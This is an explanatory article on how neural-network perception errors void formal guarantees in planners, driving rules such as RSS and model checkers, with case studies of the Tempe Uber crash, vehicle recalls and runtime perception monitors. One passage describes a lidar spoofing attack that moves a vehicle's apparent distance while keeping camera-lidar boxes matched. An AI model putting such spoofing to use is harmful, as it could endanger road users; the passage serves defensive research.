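# How perception errors undermine formal guarantees in systems that combine neural networks with symbolic planners and provers

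## What a formal guarantee covers when a neural network supplies its inputs

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has some stated property, such as that two trains never get a green signal for the same stretch of track, or that a list of robot actions ends with the bowl in the sink. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, including cases nobody tested, which makes proofs attractive wherever a failure could hurt someone.

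Proofs are about symbols, but a system's raw input is often an image, sensor data or text. In the classical setting, a person gives the reasoning software a correct description of the situation. Many newer systems use a neural network, a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, to produce the description. This perception component turns the raw input into symbols or estimates, and a symbolic component (a planner, verifier, rule engine or theorem prover) reasons over them by exact rules.

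People combine neural networks with symbolic planners because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Neural networks perceive well, but they don't guarantee valid reasoning. Symbolic planners produce reasoning that anyone can check, but they normally need an accurate description of the world before they start. Researchers divide the work similarly for text. Because large language models do not reliably judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, they are used to translate the problem into formal logic, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact rules, does the deduction. *Position* (2026), which argues for such designs, describes a network that proposes answers and an exact checker that decides which to accept. If a learned judge replaced the checker, it would accept some wrong answers, and the guarantee would be only probabilistic.

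Errors can still enter where the neural network passes its output to the symbolic system. According to *FOL-Proof* (2026), pairing language models with solvers moves the risk of incorrect reasoning to the translation step. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) similarly argues that once a robot's perception component has produced a fixed set of symbols, the planner cannot correct perceptual mistakes and has no access to the network's uncertainty.

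### Planners, model checkers and proof checkers

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) defines a classical planning problem as a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain contains actions and predicates, which are statements about the world that are either true or false, such as holding(bowl). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to which predicates are true. A state is the list of predicates that are true at a given moment, and the planner treats any predicate not on the list as false (the closed-world assumption). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. When the initial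 state has to come from a camera, a person or a system must decide from the image which predicates are true, a step known as grounding.

Katoen's (2007) *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course, describes model checking as an automated technique that takes a finite-state model of a system and a formal property and systematically checks whether the property holds in the model. In one example, three processes share a number x. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. The property to check is that x always stays between 0 and 200. The model checker finds a sequence that violates it, in which the second process tests x at 200, the third resets x to 0, and the second then subtracts 1, leaving x at −1.

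A proof checker reads a finished proof and confirms that every step follows from the rules of a logic. It does not search for proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a core program called the kernel does the checking.

All of these tools can be sound, in slightly different senses. A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal from the initial state it received, provided that the actions work as described. A model checker is sound if every property it reports as satisfied holds throughout the model. A proof checker is sound if it accepts only proofs whose conclusions follow from the axioms. None of these definitions requires the initial state, model or axioms to match the world. Logicians use a stricter definition for arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound only if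 its premises are also true. A sound tool given false symbols therefore produces a valid argument that is not sound.

### The condition attached to every guarantee

Each of these proofs supports a conditional guarantee, a statement of the form "if the inputs are right, the outcome has this property." Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call the guarantee that a solver gives "powerful but conditional." Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the condition out for machines such as cars and aircraft, in which software controls physical parts:

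(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ reads "satisfies." On the left, m is the model of the machine, x is the data used to build it, and Ĝ is the property proved about them. On the right, w is the real machine, e is its real environment, and G is the property people want. The letter u stands for m, x, w and e together, and A is the assumption that ties the model to the machine. A proof establishes only Ĝ. If A fails, Ĝ is still true of the model, but the proof doesn't show that G holds for the machine.

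Researchers often leave the perception part of A unstated. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and labeled the assumptions behind each guarantee. Only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modeling. Perception assumptions also appeared less often behind safety guarantees than behind performance claims, the reverse of what one would hope.

The condition applies even where no camera is involved. Katoen tells his students that verification of this kind is "only as good as the model of the system." The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from that of what its statement means, and Lean can settle only the first. Even the strictest available check, in which a separate tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares it with a statement written by the user, depends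 on that statement being the right one.

### One false predicate

Blocks world, a standard toy problem in planning, shows what happens when the condition fails. Merler and colleagues use a version with a single action, which moves a block to the top of a column. Its preconditions are that the block is clear, meaning nothing sits on it, and that it is not already in the target column. Suppose a yellow block sits on a red block in column 1, columns 2 and 3 are empty, and the goal is to get the red block into column 3. Given a correct description, a planner returns a plan that moves the yellow block to column 2 and then the red block to column 3.

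Now suppose the network makes one mistake and reports clear(red) as true. Both preconditions for moving the red block hold in the reported state, so the planner returns a shorter plan, to move red straight to column 3. That plan is provably correct for the state the planner received, but on the actual table the yellow block is in the way. Either the control software rejects the move or the robot grabs the red block and knocks the yellow one over. If the network keeps misjudging the same precondition, the planner can propose the same illegal action indefinitely, a failure that Merler and colleagues describe.

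The network can also make the opposite mistake and report clear(yellow) as false when it is true. No block in the reported state is clear, so no action is available, and the planner correctly concludes that no plan exists from that state. The robot stops, although two moves would solve the puzzle. When the robot has more options, the same kind of mistake may only cause a detour. If the network wrongly reports that the nearest shelf is full, the robot can still carry the milk to a less convenient one.

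Reporting a false predicate as true tends to produce an illegal action, while reporting a true one as false tends to produce a dead end. These effects reverse when a precondition requires a predicate to be false. Merler and colleagues show a household robot that had to make sure two windows were open. One was already open, but the network judged it closed. Since opening a window requires that it not be open, the mistake made the precondition look satisfied, and the planner chose an action that could not run. The effect of an error therefore depends on whether it makes a precondition look satisfied or unsatisfied. In tasks with many predicates, even small error rates compound.

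### Where wrong symbols come from

The most familiar source of perception errors is misclassification, in which the network misinterprets evidence that is present in the image. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. A radio is visible behind its gripper, and the vision-language model (a neural network that answers questions about images in words) wrongly infers that the robot is already holding the book. The plan therefore starts with a trip to the shelf. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) traces such mistakes to random sensor noise and systematic model bias. Taking another picture helps against noise but probably does much less against bias, because the network is likely to repeat the error.

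In other cases the image does not contain the evidence. Azran and colleagues also describe a robot that must bring a bowl to the sink when the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. The planner has no information that the bowl is in the cabinet, so under the closed-world assumption it treats that as false. It repeatedly sends the robot toward a bowl the robot cannot see, and the task never ends.

A plan can also fail when every reported predicate is true, because the predicates may omit a property that matters. If they cover color and position but not weight, a planner treats heavy and light blocks alike. Engineers can add a predicate, but the network then has to evaluate it. Yichao Liang and colleagues had this problem with *VisualPredicator* (2024), a system that invents predicates for robot planning. They gave heavy and light blocks different materials, and the system proposed IsWood and IsMetal,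 but the vision-language model could not evaluate either one reliably. They then tried white and black blocks, which also failed, before red and green ones worked. In a coffee-making task, the robot had to check whether a jug was full before pouring, and the model judged this so poorly that the team used a predefined predicate instead.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers measured error rates and the data that the system meets in use, undermines the measurements themselves. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop of a vision-based machine as four equations:

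oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ),  ŝₜ = h(oₜ),  uₜ = π(ŝₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

At time t the machine is in the true state sₜ. The sensor g turns that state and the surroundings eₜ into an observation oₜ, such as a camera image. The network h turns the image into an estimated state ŝₜ, the controller π picks an action uₜ from the estimate, and the dynamics f apply that action to the true state sₜ to produce the next one. An error in h therefore displaces the machine, and the next image is taken from the wrong place. How often h errs depends on the distribution of the surroundings. Error rates measured on sunny afternoons may not hold at dusk, and a proof that uses those rates would not reveal the change.

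### Putting numbers on perception errors

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true state, how often the network reports each possible state. Suppose that somebody shows a network 200 photographs of blocks, half of them clear and half covered:

| True state | Network reports "clear" | Network reports "not clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (100 photographs) | 95 | 5 |
| Covered (100 photographs) | 10 | 90 |

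The 10 and the 5 correspond to the two kinds of wrong predicate in the blocks example. Engineers can replace the camera and the network in a formal model with the corresponding error rates, a substitution researchers call a probabilistic abstraction. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites work that did this for an airplane taxiing with a vision network.

How far to trust a report depends on how common clear blocks are, as well as on the matrix. If half the blocks the robot meets are clear, a report of "clear" is right 95 times out of 105, or about 90% of the time. If only one block in five is clear, the figure is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%, with the same network and the same matrix. Even moving the robot from a tidy table to a cluttered one is a distribution shift of this kind.

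Many networks can also attach a confidence to each answer. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, get one from a vision-language model by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No." Confidences are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a network that answered "50%" for each of the 200 photographs above would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Guarantees can still depend on calibration. For example, Wu and Yu prove a result about when planning converges that no longer holds if calibration is poor.

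A belief is a probability distribution over the possible true states. In an example from Azran and Keren, a kitchen robot is putting away groceries, and the model assigns a 60% probability to the top shelf being clear and 95% to the bottom shelf being clear. Azran and Keren treat the two judgments as independent, though they expect this to be false in practice. Under that assumption, the probability is 57% that both shelves are clear, 38% that only the bottom one is, 3% that only the top one is, and 2% that neither is. A planner that receives only the most likely state, "both clear," may send the milk to the top shelf, where a glass jar stands out of view.

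### What engineers can do about it

One response is to give the symbolic component a belief over states, or a set of plausible states, instead of a single guess. In the kitchen, a plan that must work in both of the two most likely states puts the milk on the bottom shelf. Azran and colleagues point out that if the true state is in the set, the plan is valid from that state, at least within the symbolic model. The guarantee is still conditional, but the condition is easier to meet. The two states together hold 95% of the belief, but this equals the real chance that the set contains the true state only if the belief is well calibrated. Conformal prediction, which outputs sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, doesn't need a well-calibrated belief but does need suitable calibration data.

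Engineers can also check the system while it runs. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when an assumption or requirement appears to be violated. It might catch the first mistake in the blocks example, since the reported state contained both on(yellow, red) and clear(red), which cannot both be true. A shield blocks actions it cannot show to be safe. Monitors and shields usually depend on their own sensor data, so they can miss real errors and can halt a system that was working correctly.

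When the input is text, it may be possible to verify the translation itself. The solver's answer can miss a mistranslation. For example, Singh and colleagues flip one "greater than" sign to "less than" in a formal problem. Both versions have solutions, so the solver returns the same verdict for each, although they mean different things. When the statement is a theorem, researchers call this kind of mismatch with the original meaning a misformalization. To tell two versions apart, Singh and colleagues use a solver to test whether each implies the other. This test requires a trusted reference version, which nobody has when the problem is new, so they train a language model to predict the test's result from the problem and the translation alone. The check on the translation is then also a learned component with its own error rate.

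## A proved driving rule and a misclassified pedestrian

Driving is an obvious place to want a formal guarantee, because testing alone would take too long. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by test-driving would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They therefore proposed proving the planner safe, using a set of rules they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

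RSS guarantees that a car following its rules will never cause a crash, and that if every road user follows them, nobody will crash. The car can still be hit by others, for example when it is boxed in on a highway. The rules turn common-sense principles, such as not hitting someone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas that software can check.

### The following distance

Suppose that one car follows another on a single-lane road. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car reacts only after a delay, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The gap is safe if both cars can still stop without touching, which requires a distance of at least

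d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. Afterwards, b_min is its minimum braking, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the rear car can use that road too. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

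When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a until the response time ends, after which it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction over time. The rear car starts in a safe situation, and a collision can happen only after the gap becomes dangerous. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the required response to prevent a collision, and the response ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at a standstill. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves the absence of collisions formally in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

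The proof assumes that the front car does not reverse and does not brake harder than b_max. The rear car cannot know the front car's real braking limit, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value. A high value is safer but makes the rear car overly cautious. If b_max were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. To apply the formula, the rear car must also use its sensors to measure the gap and the front car's speed.

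### What a wrong speed does to the rule

For example, a rear car travels at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and has a response time of 0.5 seconds. It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m before it reacts and 55.1 m while braking, or 65.4 m in all. If the front car travels at 15 m/s, it can stop in as little as 14.1 m, so the rule requires a gap of about 51.3 m.

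Now suppose perception reports the front car's speed as 20 m/s. The formula subtracts 25 m instead of 14.1 m, and the required gap shrinks to about 40.4 m. The rear car can close to that distance while obeying the rule, but it is then about 11 m too close. Because it is gaining by 5 m/s, it also detects the danger about two seconds late.

If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car responds with the minimum braking the rule requires, the rear car hits it at about 9 m/s (21 mph). Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 would just avoid the collision, so the error does not make a crash certain, but it removes the guarantee, which covered only a front car travelling at 20 m/s.

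The opposite error is much less serious. If the front car is doing 20 m/s and perception reports 15, the rear car stays 11 m farther back than it needs to. If perception misses the front car, the rule has no vehicle to apply to and requires no gap.

### Sensing errors outside the proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They design the planner assuming a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and they treat sensing errors separately, as a matter of probability. A sensing system can miss an object, report one that does not exist, get a position or speed wrong, or misread what something means, such as the color of a traffic light. For safety, they care most about errors that change whether a situation is judged dangerous. They call an error a safety-critical miss if it makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a safety-critical ghost if it makes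 a safe situation look dangerous, which can lead the car to brake hard with another vehicle close behind.

They expect ordinary measurement errors to do little harm, because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps well beyond the minimum distance. In the example above, that would work only if the car kept at least 11 m more than the minimum. Even a small error can have serious consequences. In one of their examples, a car travels at 30 m/s toward a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, and the sensors misplace that vehicle by 5 m. The error is under 3.5% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle seems to be in the car's lane or at the side of the road, and so whether the car needs to start braking firmly. They therefore recommend measuring positions relative to the lanes.

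Their target is fewer than one safety-critical mistake in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and testing a single sensing system to that standard would take more than a billion hours of data. They propose building three subsystems on different technologies, each of which judges whether the situation is dangerous, and going with the majority. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

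6·c·p²

where c measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. With p = 10⁻⁵ and fully independent errors (c = 1), the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testing each subsystem separately then takes on the order of 100,000 hours, instead of a billion.

The argument depends heavily on c. With p = 10⁻⁵, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. If the subsystems always failed at the same moments, c would be 100,000 and the bound would be 60,000 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is low because the sensors fail in different ways. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects but struggle in bad weather. Snow or heavy rain may cause a camera to miss an object, but tends to make lidar, which measures distance with laser light, report an object that isn't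 there. This is plausible, but they give no measured value for c. Other researchers have tried to include sensing errors in the rules themselves. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, cites one such variant, PURSS.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's planner had no formal guarantee, so the crash did not refute a proof, but the case is useful because investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the perception software's output and how the planner used it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental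 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the full timeline.

Uber's software labeled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," and used the label to determine what it expected the object to do next. It usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assumed no particular goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the person's movement if the pedestrian label stayed the same. The software predicted an object's path from its expected goal and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that history.

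| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
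| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors picked the woman up when the car was about 350 feet away, but for the next four seconds the software predicted no conflict. The "vehicle" and "bicycle" labels implied that she was traveling along the road, and the "other" label implied that she was standing still, but she was crossing the road. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which it could have used to work out that she was moving toward the car's lane. Such frequent label changes are a warning sign that a runtime monitor can look for.

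RSS alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the reported state contained an object beside the car's lane that was either stationary or moving parallel to the car, which gives a distance rule little basis for intervening. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would call this a safety-critical miss. A majority vote might not have caught it either, because radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian and the software misinterpreted the detections. Subsystems that shared the same assumptions about where people cross could easily have been wrong at the same time.

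By the time the software determined that she would be in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. In such an emergency, the software also withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden maneuvers. After the delay, the car could not avoid the collision within its limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced its speed by only about 8 mph, so most of the chance to save her had passed before the delay began.

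### Perception, design and supervision

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB regarded this as the kind of perception error Uber should have expected from a system still under development, and focused on why nothing else compensated for it.

Several of the reasons were design choices. Uber's software discarded tracking history and did not include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals, even though the company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers. The software also withheld emergency braking, and did not brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid. Uber had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at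 under 10 mph in the others. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case results.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, account for jaywalking, and brake without the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. The simulation does not show whether the planner changes would have been enough if perception had made the same mistakes again, because in that run the label was correct.

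Supervision also failed. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one.

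A proof about the planner could have exposed some of these problems. For instance, Uber would have had to count the one-second delay in the car's response time, so the car would have had to start braking from farther away. But the proof would not have corrected the perception system's misclassification of the pedestrian.

### Later investigations

A 2025 recall comes closer to the following-distance example. In May of that year, a Rivian R1S was using Highway Assist, which helps with steering, acceleration and braking, in stop-and-go traffic when it ran into the vehicle ahead at 6 mph. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (NHTSA, 2025), Rivian blames a misclassification and a driver who did not brake. The filing describes the defect as software that "may fail to correctly identify a lead vehicle." Nobody was hurt, and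 Rivian fixed the problem by changing how the software classifies objects. The recall covered 24,214 vehicles, of which 24,150 had the fix by late July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). As in Tempe, the system relied on a person to catch its mistakes, and the person did not react in time.

The wrong classification can also come from a person. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus was "a school bus with active signals." The worker answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB's account suggests that the car was right to stop and that it drove on because of the wrong answer.

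Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in behavior, in which cars that had stopped for a bus would set off again while it was still signaling. Another Waymo recall is a clearer case of correct perception with a bad response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, which a better classifier would not fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, writes that the agency is questioning whether the 2025 school bus fix worked.

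## Runtime monitors that check a vehicle's perception

A runtime monitor looks for contradictions in a car's perception, because the car has no ground truth to compare it with on the road. For example, the monitor can flag an object that is labeled a parked van and then a pedestrian. If the radar reports an object where the camera reports an empty road, the monitor can flag that too, since at least one of them is wrong.

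### Rules about how detections change over time

For each camera frame, an object detector outputs a list of objects, each with a class (such as "vehicle"), a confidence and a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object). A tracker then gives every object an ID that should stay the same from frame to frame. Engineers can write rules about these lists in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time. Most temporal logics assume a fixed number of signals, but the number of objects on a street varies. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) handles this with expressions for "every object in this frame" and "some object in this frame." It also adds a way to refer back to earlier frames.

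*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks such rules as the frames arrive, using an extension of TQTL that can also compare bounding boxes. One rule requires that any object detected with more than 80% confidence was also detected in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. It skips objects near the edge of the image, which often enter or leave the camera's view and would cause false alarms. Another rule requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, each check took less than a millisecond. The experiments measured only computing time, so they don't show how many perception errors the rules would catch.

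A simple rule of this type is that an object tracked for k frames keeps its class:

∀ id ∈ D(t): [id ∈ D(t−1) ∧ … ∧ id ∈ D(t−k)] ⇒ C(id, t) = C(id, t−1)

Here D(t) is the set of object IDs in frame t, and C(id, t) is the class that the detector gives an object in that frame. The sign ∀ reads "for every," ∧ reads "and," and ⇒ reads "implies." Suppose that k is 3 and the detector produces these labels:

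| What is really there | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Other | True alarm in frame 5 |
| Cyclist who gets off and walks | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | False alarm in frame 4 |
| Woman pushing a bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | No alarm |

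The van's label changes although the van does not, so the alarm is correct. The cyclist's label also changes, but both labels are correct, so that alarm is false. The woman's label is wrong in every frame, and the rule raises no alarm because the label never changes.

A larger k prevents alarms while the label of a distant object is still settling, but it leaves new objects unchecked for longer. The rule also never applies if the tracker assigns a new ID whenever the label changes, because then no object builds up a history. In the Tempe crash, a rule like this could have flagged the pedestrian's changing labels only if her ID had stayed the same.

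All of these rules need a network to turn the image into classes and boxes first. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) argues that this step is often expensive and brittle, and proposes writing temporal rules directly about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents an image. For example, a rule can require the current embedding to stay far from those of scenes the robot should avoid. This removes the labeling step, but the rule then depends on how well the embeddings capture which images are similar.

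### Agreement between sensors and modules

Comparing sensors can reveal a mistake that stays the same over time. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies this idea in a monitor for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, lidar and radar, and a fusion module combines the results. The monitor compares the outputs of every pair of these four modules, testing whether both contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both cover, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 m of each other, and whether they have the same class. The six pairs give 18 tests.

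A failed test does not identify the faulty component. If the camera and the lidar disagree, either could be wrong. But if the radar agrees with the lidar and both disagree with the camera, a camera fault is the simplest explanation. One of the team's algorithms generalizes this reasoning by searching for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. Another learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, and uses those rates to infer the most likely faults.

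There is a mathematical limit to how many simultaneous faults such tests can identify. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted the theory from research on computers whose processors test one another. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly when there are at most κ faults. For the Apollo setup, κ is 5 if a test fails whenever either of the outputs it compares is wrong. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, as can happen when two classifiers trained on similar data make the same mistake. If a test may also pass when only one output is wrong, κ is zero, so the tests cannot guarantee identifying even a single fault. That last assumption is the easiest to satisfy in practice, and Antonante and colleagues used it in their own implementation.

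The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments. The team ran Apollo in a driving simulator, in scenes that included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and turkeys on the road. Their best algorithm judged 93% of the possible faults correctly, but this overstates its accuracy because most faults are absent most of the time. About 85% of the faults it reported were real, and it found about 67% of those that occurred. A cruder method, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at the simpler task of deciding whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the best fault-identifying algorithm, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

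### Unfamiliar images and implausible scenes

Other monitors examine the input instead of the output. An out-of-distribution score estimates how different an image is from the images used to train the perception network. SelfOracle is one monitor of this type, and Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested it against their own design in *EvoEye*. It uses a separate network trained to reconstruct images from normal driving. That network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the car has met conditions its perception component did not learn to handle.

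However, a detector can recognize a truck correctly in odd lighting and miss a pedestrian on an ordinary afternoon, so an image's unfamiliarity doesn't establish whether perception has failed. Antonante and colleagues suggest treating the score as one more diagnostic test, which fails above some threshold. This seems right, since the score then counts as evidence of an error but is not the only evidence.

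A scene graph represents each object as a node and each relationship between objects, such as "in front of" or "next to," as a link between nodes. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses scene graphs to detect an attack that ordinary sensor comparisons miss. The attacker tampers with the lidar data so that a vehicle appears much closer or farther away, but in the same direction from the car. In the camera image, the false position covers almost the same area as the true one, so the camera and lidar boxes still match. The attacker can shift a vehicle's apparent position by more than 40 m this way while the overlap score stays above 0.9 out of 1.

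To catch attacks on a vehicle's perception, Hallyburton and Pajic build one scene graph per sensor and compare them. They use a large pretrained model to build the graph from the camera image, and geometric rules to build the one from lidar positions. In a simulated scene, an attack moved a van, and the van's relationship to a truck then differed between the two graphs. This feasibility study works through only one scene, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would work. Hallyburton and Pajic also warn that noisy sensor data can make the graphs incomplete and the conclusions wrong, and that large models are too slow for use on the road.

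### Forecasting a violation before it happens

In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) point out that most monitors detect a violation only after it has happened. That is too late if the violation is a collision. Predictive monitors instead forecast whether the system is about to break a requirement.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) describes a monitor of this kind with a statistical guarantee. The monitor uses signal temporal logic (STL), which can express requirements such as "for the next five seconds, the car stays within 2 m of the center of its lane." Each requirement has a robustness value, the margin by which the car meets it. If the car drifts at most 1.5 m from the center, the margin is 0.5 m. A negative margin means a violation.

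Engineers first train a network to forecast the car's path from its recent movements. They then run the network on a separate set of K calibration drives and record, for each drive, how far the forecast margin exceeded the real one. After sorting these errors from smallest to largest, they choose the one at position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where δ is the failure probability they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 calibration drives and δ = 0.05, p is 191. The 191st smallest error becomes the safety allowance, C. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm unless the forecast margin is larger than C. If C is 0.4 m, a forecast margin of 0.6 m passes, while 0.3 m sets off the alarm even though the forecast itself contains no violation.

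The guarantee assumes that the new drive is exchangeable with the 200 calibration drives, meaning that the order of the 201 drives makes no statistical difference. The new drive's error is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 191 is just over 95%. This probability is an average over all drives, so the monitor could do better than 95% in dry weather and worse in rain.

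The method worked about as well as predicted in theory. Two neural network controllers each steered a simulated car around a long bend 100 times, and the error stayed within the allowance in 95 drives for each controller. For a stricter requirement about returning to the center of the lane, the counts were 98 and 92.

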